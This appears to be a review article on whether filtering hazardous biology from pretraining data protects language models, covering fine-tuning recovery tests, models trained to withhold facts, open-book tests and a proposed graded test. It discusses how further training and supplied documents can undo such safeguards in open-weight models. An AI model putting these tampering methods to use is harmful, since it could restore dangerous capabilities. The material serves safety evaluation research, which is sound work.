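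They also tested a case that resembles Token Inoculation, in which a model withholds some facts but gives similar ones. They taught a model the invented birthdays, then trained it to withhold those of certain people. Its accuracy was 35% on the withheld birthdays and 82% on the others. After they trained it on some of the withheld birthdays, its accuracy on the remaining withheld ones rose to 83%. The same test would therefore probably reveal the hidden knowledge in a model made with Token Inoculation.

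A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. If a model still stored each fact in a different part of its parameters, training on some facts might not bring back the others. The method also requires knowledge that can be split into separate facts, and Deeb and Roger point out that an ability such as programming is hard to split this way. Diagnosing a failed experiment is too, so the method can't easily test the practical skills that matter most for hazardous biology.

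### How far the Deep Ignorance models resisted

To test recovery, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for another 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. By their count, none of ten earlier studies had tried as much further training. The text came from WMDP's papers, so the training could teach the models some of the answers directly.

Even so, the filtered models remained substantially resistant until the end of the test, while earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred training steps. The paper reports a more than tenfold improvement over safeguards added after pretraining. Adding circuit breaking, one of those later safeguards, may have made the filtered models slightly more resistant.

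A second test, which used unrelated text, gives better evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues repeated the further training with Wikipedia articles in place of the biology papers. The filtered models' hazard scores stayed the same, while the scores of models protected only by circuit breaking quickly rose again. General encyclopaedia articles can hardly have taught those models the answers to specialised virology questions, so circuit breaking must have left the knowledge in place. The filtered models showed no such recovery, and filtering doesn't train a model to withhold anything, so there is little reason to suspect that they were hiding knowledge.

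O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. They argue that anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of these runs costs about $50. The 305 million tokens amount to only 0.06% of the number used in pretraining.

The Wikipedia experiment suggests that a recovery test might need much more training. Its filtered model recovered after reading about 62% as much biology as the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues' recovery test used only about 6% as much text as their less strict two-step filter had removed, assuming that the removed documents (0.94% of the total) were of average length and so contained nearly 5 billion tokens. The comparison is rough, because a collection of specialist papers should teach more per token than scattered web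 pages. But we would expect a model that lacked the knowledge to resist this much training, and the test provides little evidence about what would happen after ten times as much.

O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training text than computing power. Their own further training used WMDP's ready-made collection, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. They acknowledge that little is known about how the effort spent on such a collection affects the result. The protection therefore depends partly on what text an attacker can find, which the developer of an open model doesn't control.

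### Recovery at different model sizes

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford measured how much further training filtered models needed to recover medical knowledge. They trained the models on medical papers until each predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they applied RMU to unfiltered models and measured how much training those models needed to recover.

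At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model recovered with the fewest tokens. These are the amounts that the filtered models needed, relative to it:

| Filter | Tokens needed compared with unlearning |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 times as many |
| Loss masking | 3 times as many |
| Token removal | 13 times as many |

The figure for document filtering is surprisingly small, given that the document filter in the Wikipedia experiment required more than six times as many tokens as RMU did. One possible reason is that RMU had raised the loss on medical text well above that of the filtered models, so the unlearned model's loss had to fall further, although most of the drop came almost at once. The filters also differed. Wikipedia's articles come with topic labels, while Rathi and Radford's classifier had to find medical documents on the web and could miss some. For document filters,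 these results support a much smaller advantage than Maiwald and colleagues describe. They write that undoing a strict filter takes "orders of magnitude" more computing than undoing a safeguard added after training.

A filtered model could also match the unfiltered model's loss with less medical knowledge. Further training on medical papers teaches the filtered model how such papers are written as well as what they contain, and the unfiltered model hasn't had this extra training. Deeb and Roger's comparison is fairer in this respect because they gave the original model the same further training.

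Larger models needed less further training to regain the knowledge, as a share of their pretraining, whether they had been filtered or unlearned. The share fell faster for unlearned models, so filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size, even though filtering itself became easier to undo relative to pretraining.

Maiwald and colleagues found that the total computing needed for recovery rose with model size in their protein models. Both results can hold, because the computing needed for pretraining can grow faster than the computing needed for recovery. Larger models also use more computing per token, so they don't necessarily need more text to recover.

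### Slow recovery without missing knowledge

Fast recovery after unrelated training is strong evidence that the knowledge was still in the model. Slow recovery is weaker evidence that the knowledge is missing, because other things can slow a model's learning, including safeguards designed to do so. Deeb and Roger tested one such safeguard, RepNoise, and found that the held-out facts came back once they had searched widely enough for suitable training settings.

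*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) applies this objection to the *Deep Ignorance* models. The researchers changed how the unfiltered model's parameters are represented, which made it recover about as slowly as the strongly filtered model. The unfiltered model had been trained on all the hazardous text, so slow recovery alone can't show that a model wasn't. The paper suggests that filtering may add little or no resistance to further training once researchers account for this effect.

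That would be a serious problem for developers who rely on filtering to protect open models. It does less to weaken the claim that the filtered models lack the knowledge, because they also scored at chance on cloze questions and did not recover the knowledge after training on Wikipedia articles.

The paper also shows mathematically that a model can contain no information about a removed dataset and still recover in a single training step. In practice, a model trained on a lot of ordinary biology may quickly learn a neighbouring subject that was absent from its training data. Recovery speed therefore depends on related knowledge and how easily the parameters change, as well as on whether the knowledge is already there.

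Glarou and Jaggi show that a model can recover slowly for reasons other than missing knowledge. They filtered medical text out of the pretraining corpus and also trained some models, throughout pretraining, to predict such text badly. At 1 billion parameters, these models needed more than 20 times as many tokens to recover as models trained with filtering alone. Both kinds of model learned from the same filtered corpus, so the extra resistance can't come from training on less medical text. This resistance is useful to a developer worried about misuse, whatever its source, but it makes recovery speed harder to interpret for a researcher trying to find out what a filter removed.

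### Where filtering gave less protection

Results from OpenAI are less encouraging than those from *Deep Ignorance*. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) examines how dangerous the company's open-weight gpt-oss models could become with further training. OpenAI had reduced the biology-related data in the models' pretraining. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model with similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way, and expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology. However, gpt-oss's biology scores were in line with its general ability, and the paper concludes that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

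The paper also draws the more hopeful inference that an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology data, since reducing that data made so little difference. Neither inference is very secure, because the two models differed in more than their biology data. OpenAI also only reduced that data, so a stricter filter might have had a larger effect.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, reached a more negative conclusion about models of biological sequences. They introduced BioRiskEval, which tests what such models can predict about viruses, and applied it to Evo 2, which learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text. Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals and plants) from its training data.

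The researchers trained Evo 2 further on some viruses and tested it on others, which resembles Deeb and Roger's method. When the test and training species belonged to the same genus, perplexity on the test species fell within 50 steps to the level of harmless sequences from Evo 2's original training data. Recovery was much harder across different genera. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20%, but it remained above the harmless level. In another, 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement.

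Related viruses have similar sequences, so training on one teaches a model a lot about another. Fast recovery within a genus therefore doesn't show that Evo 2 already contained knowledge of the missing species. Deeb and Roger chose independent facts to prevent this problem. The result still counts against trying to protect a model by removing only the most dangerous species, because the close relatives left in the training data can supply much of what the filter took out.

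BioRiskEval also tests whether a model can predict the effects of mutations. The rank correlation between Evo 2's predictions and laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 2,000 steps of further training. But fitting a simple formula to the values in Evo 2's hidden layers gave 0.159 without further training the model. Both results were close to that of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. In a separate test on the virulence of influenza strains, predictions from the hidden layers had a correlation of up to 0.46.

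The formula learns from measurements of viruses, so it could supply some of the knowledge itself. To check this, Wei and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to a Llama model, which was trained on ordinary text rather than DNA. Evo 2's correlations were 53% higher for mutations and 77% higher for virulence, so Llama's must have been about 0.10 and 0.26. A good part of the apparent knowledge doesn't depend on training on DNA. The rest probably comes from general patterns that Evo 2 learned from other organisms, and a filter aimed at certain viruses leaves those patterns in place.

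The comparison with ESM 2 is also weaker evidence than a comparison between two models trained with the same recipe. ESM 2 is a different kind of model, and the researchers had to score its predictions differently. Its own correlation is low, so a model can match it and still predict poorly. Wei, Siegel and Henderson say in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a summary of the work for general readers, that Evo 2's predictions remain too weak for reliable misuse. The researchers tested only this one model, and measured virulence only for influenza A.

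BioRiskEval and *Deep Ignorance* may have reached different conclusions mostly because they tested different kinds of knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* tested mainly specific facts, which are hard to infer from other text. The effect of a mutation depends partly on rules that hold across many organisms, so a sequence model can learn some of those rules without seeing the viruses that a developer wants to exclude.

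## Testing whether supplied documents make up for missing knowledge

A model that has never learned a fact may still use it well when a user pastes it into the prompt. Recovery tests don't measure this ability because they change the model's parameters, while a pasted document changes only the input. Researchers can measure it by giving the model questions along with passages that contain the answers (an open-book test), then comparing the score with the model's score on the same questions without the passages (a closed-book test). A model that fails the closed-book test but passes the open-book test was missing only the fact. A model that fails both may be unable to use text on the subject.

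Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that removing knowledge from a model may not be enough, because even a model that never saw the forbidden material can act on it once someone describes the missing piece. They imagine a model that has never read about tigers but knows what a cat is and what "big" and "striped" mean. If a user tells it that a tiger is a big, striped cat, it can then reason about tigers. Removing "big" and "striped" as well would prevent this, but the model needs both to reason about zebras. They support their argument with examples like this one and report no measurements.

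### The paired test in Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues measured how supplied documents affected their filtered models. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,000 abstracts from WMDP's hazardous papers and had it write four-option questions that the abstracts answer. Each model took the 1,000-question test once without the abstracts and once with them.

The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts but did much better with them, scoring only slightly below the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking made it harder to get answers from the filtered models, even when the abstract was supplied. Combining further training with supplied text defeated every safeguard tested.

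The filters therefore removed facts but left the models most of their ability to read a short biological text and reason about it. Trouble with the multiple-choice format can't be the main reason for the low closed-book scores, because the same models answered the same questions well once they had the abstract.

The test covers very little of what a person planning an attack would need. O'Brien and colleagues compare it to a search tool with perfect retrieval, which never returns noisy, misleading or conflicting text. The model didn't have to decide what to look for, choose between sources or combine them over a long practical task. A small deficit on single questions could also grow over many steps. Suppose all 20 steps of a task must succeed, and the unfiltered model gets each step right 95% of the time and the filtered model 90%. With no chance to correct mistakes, the unfiltered model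 would finish the task 36% of the time and the filtered model 12%.

### The dispute over search tools

Some people take the open-book result as a reason to care less about what a model has stored, because a filter only forces a model that can search the web to look things up. Rathi and Radford raise a related worry in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, that large filtered models might learn a dangerous ability from a few examples supplied by a search tool.

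The best support for this view comes from Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*. They trained models on text in which placeholders replaced the names of people, places and other entities, then compared them with models trained on the original text. The models trained without names could recall almost no facts about named things, but they did better than the ordinary models when a keyword search over Wikipedia supplied passages. At 1.7 billion parameters, they scored 63.4 against 52.8 on TriviaQA and 44.9 against 35.7 on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google.

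This is good evidence that a model can make up for missing facts when given documents to read, but the experiment removed much less than a hazard filter does. A model that has never seen the name of a particular virus can still have been trained on thousands of pages about how viruses spread, which a hazard filter also discards. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned every model on training questions from each test, so all of them had been trained for the task.

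Stored knowledge also affects how well a model searches. *Glasseek* (2026) tested models without search on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the questions, while open models built on a smaller Qwen model averaged 1.5%. The paper suggests that a strong model may guess candidates from memory and use search mainly to check them. A model trained on filtered text would have fewer good guesses to check.

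Retrieval doesn't always match training, either. In *MemSFT* (2026), giving a 14-billion-parameter model keyword search over 500,000 biology-related training examples didn't improve its specialist performance as much as adding a separate memory module trained on such examples. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI says that browsing substantially improves scores on tests of biological risk. But gpt-oss remained below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after extra training with a browser and practice at that task. Search seems to help most when the answer is written down somewhere and least when the model has to diagnose a problem.

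People who still value filtering make three further arguments. O'Brien and colleagues make one of them themselves: a person who can give a model a search tool could use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. The relevant quantity is

uplift = success of a person with documents and the model − success of the same person with documents alone

The argument holds almost by design for the questions in their own test, because they wanted questions that would be trivial for a non-expert holding the abstract, who therefore wouldn't need a model. It is much weaker when the documents are a hundred technical papers, because a model can read them in minutes, explain the terms and pick out the few that matter. Measuring how much that helps someone would require an experiment with people, and the open-book test had no human participants.

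Supplied documents may not make up for missing knowledge that is spread thinly over many texts. A model might absorb a habit of troubleshooting from thousands of laboratory reports, none of which explains it. A search would return a few of those reports, and a model without the habit might learn little from them. Some laboratory knowledge isn't written down at all, so no search will find it, but this limits filtered and unfiltered models alike because that knowledge isn't in the pretraining corpus either.

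The third argument is that a developer can control what a closed model reads. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model a database of sensitive biology when it works for trusted users, and withholding the database from everyone else. This is an advantage over an unfiltered model, which has the knowledge in every conversation. But users can paste in their own documents, so the developer would also have to screen prompts. Rathi and Radford think filtering makes such screening easier, because a model that lacks the background has to reason about the subject at length in writing, which gives a monitor more to detect.

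None of this helps with open models, because anyone who downloads one can attach any search tool and remove any monitor. These are the models for which developers most need a safeguard that is hard to undo. An open model's closed-book score is therefore a poor guide to what it can do with a good collection of documents, and it is a worse guide if documents can replace background knowledge as well as they replace facts.

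### Why easy reading questions mislead

Suppose a model is given an abstract reporting that a strain of yeast grew fastest at 30 °C. It can answer "At what temperature did the strain grow fastest?" by finding the number. Now suppose it is asked why the same strain stopped growing after a brewer kept it at 30 °C for two days. The abstract rules out temperature as the cause, but the model still has to know that yeast can run out of sugar or be poisoned by the alcohol it produces. A filter that removed most text on microbiology could make the model get the second question wrong even if it still answered the first correctly.

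It isn't clear how many of O'Brien and colleagues' questions were of the harder sort. They describe the questions as trivial to answer with the abstract, but they prompted Claude to write challenging, PhD-level questions that required deep understanding and solid background knowledge. The filtered models' good scores suggest that most of the questions needed little background. The remaining gap to the unfiltered model may come from the questions that needed more, which would fit their suggestion that models perform best when they combine stored knowledge with supplied text.

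Training experiments also suggest that background matters. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) added two kinds of text to a model's training material. Text about the surrounding context helped more with recalling facts, while text explaining the prerequisites helped more with inference. The prerequisite text contained the answers no more often than the other text did, so the model probably gained from understanding the subject better.

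Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a more extreme case in *Introducing talkie*. They trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, only on text from before 1931. They then showed talkie and smaller models of the same kind a few example Python programs and gave each model 100 attempts at writing a new program for each problem. The models did far worse than models with the same architecture trained on the modern web. Every correct answer was either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, a model turned a function for encoding messages into one for decoding them by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

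Scores rose slowly with scale, so larger models may get more out of a few examples. Scanning errors in the old books made the training text worse, which probably explains some of the gap. Still, talkie did about as well as its modern twin on basic language and number tasks, so general weakness is unlikely to explain most of it. The models could copy and adapt the example programs they were given but could hardly go beyond them. A programming textbook might have helped more.

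Models with plenty of background knowledge also struggle when a task depends on unfamiliar documents. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 1,899 tasks, along with documents containing all the new information needed. In one task, the model has to decide cases under the laws of an invented country. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1%. Newer models should do better, but the results show that a model can score well on reading questions and still use documents poorly.

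### A test with graded support

A harder test would give filtered and unfiltered models the same practical tasks with increasing amounts of help. For a filter that removed microbiology, the task could be to work out why a yeast culture stopped growing:

| Support | What the model receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| None | The task alone | Recall everything |
| Mixed documents | Twenty papers, three of them relevant | Select, combine and apply |
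| Selected documents | The three relevant papers | Combine and apply |
| Documents and background | The three papers and a textbook chapter | Apply, with the basics explained |
| Answer stated | A passage that gives the solution | Read |

O'Brien and colleagues tested the first and last levels, using questions instead of practical tasks. The middle levels would show whether supplied text can replace background knowledge. Suppose the unfiltered model scores 60% with the three papers and the filtered one scores 35%. If the chapter raises these scores to 63% and 58%, it has made up for most of what the filter removed. If it raises them to 63% and 38%, the filter has removed something that a chapter can't quickly restore.

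The specific facts should be new to both models, or the model trained on unfiltered text will have an advantage in knowing the facts as well as the background. Dou and colleagues did this by inventing material, altering real documents and using obscure or very recent sources. The yeast could be an invented strain with invented properties. Asking the questions without the documents can then identify any that models can answer anyway. *RECON* (2026), a test of memory over long documents, had three models attempt all 1,604 of its questions this way and flagged those that at least two got right.

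To check that the documents themselves aren't lowering the model's scores, researchers could add irrelevant papers of the same length and run a matching test on a subject the filter didn't target. If the filtered model also does worse than the unfiltered one on that subject, it has a general problem with long documents. Researchers could measure uplift directly by giving the relevant papers to non-experts, with and without the model.

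Model size is the main practical difficulty. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave small models passages containing the answers to questions they had just failed. A 7-billion-parameter model then got 14.6% of these questions right, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 10.0%, and a 360-million-parameter model got none. The passages also made the 7-billion-parameter model lose 42% of the answers it had previously got right.

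Those figures probably make small models look worse than they are. Pandey compressed the models to save memory and required answers to match the reference almost word for word. Accepting partial and wordy answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. From a sample of about 2% of Wikipedia, Pandey chose passages because they contained the words of the answer, so some may have mentioned the answer without supporting it. O'Brien and colleagues' models were about the same size and did well, probably because they could match the abstract against four options.

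Even so, a small proxy model could fail the middle levels because it is bad at using documents, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the filter would also work on a much larger target model. The tasks must therefore be easy enough that the small unfiltered model does clearly better with documents than without. The developer should also test the finished target model with the same documents before release. This doesn't require a second pretraining run, because the risk depends on what the filtered model can do, and an unfiltered twin is needed only to measure what the filter changed.
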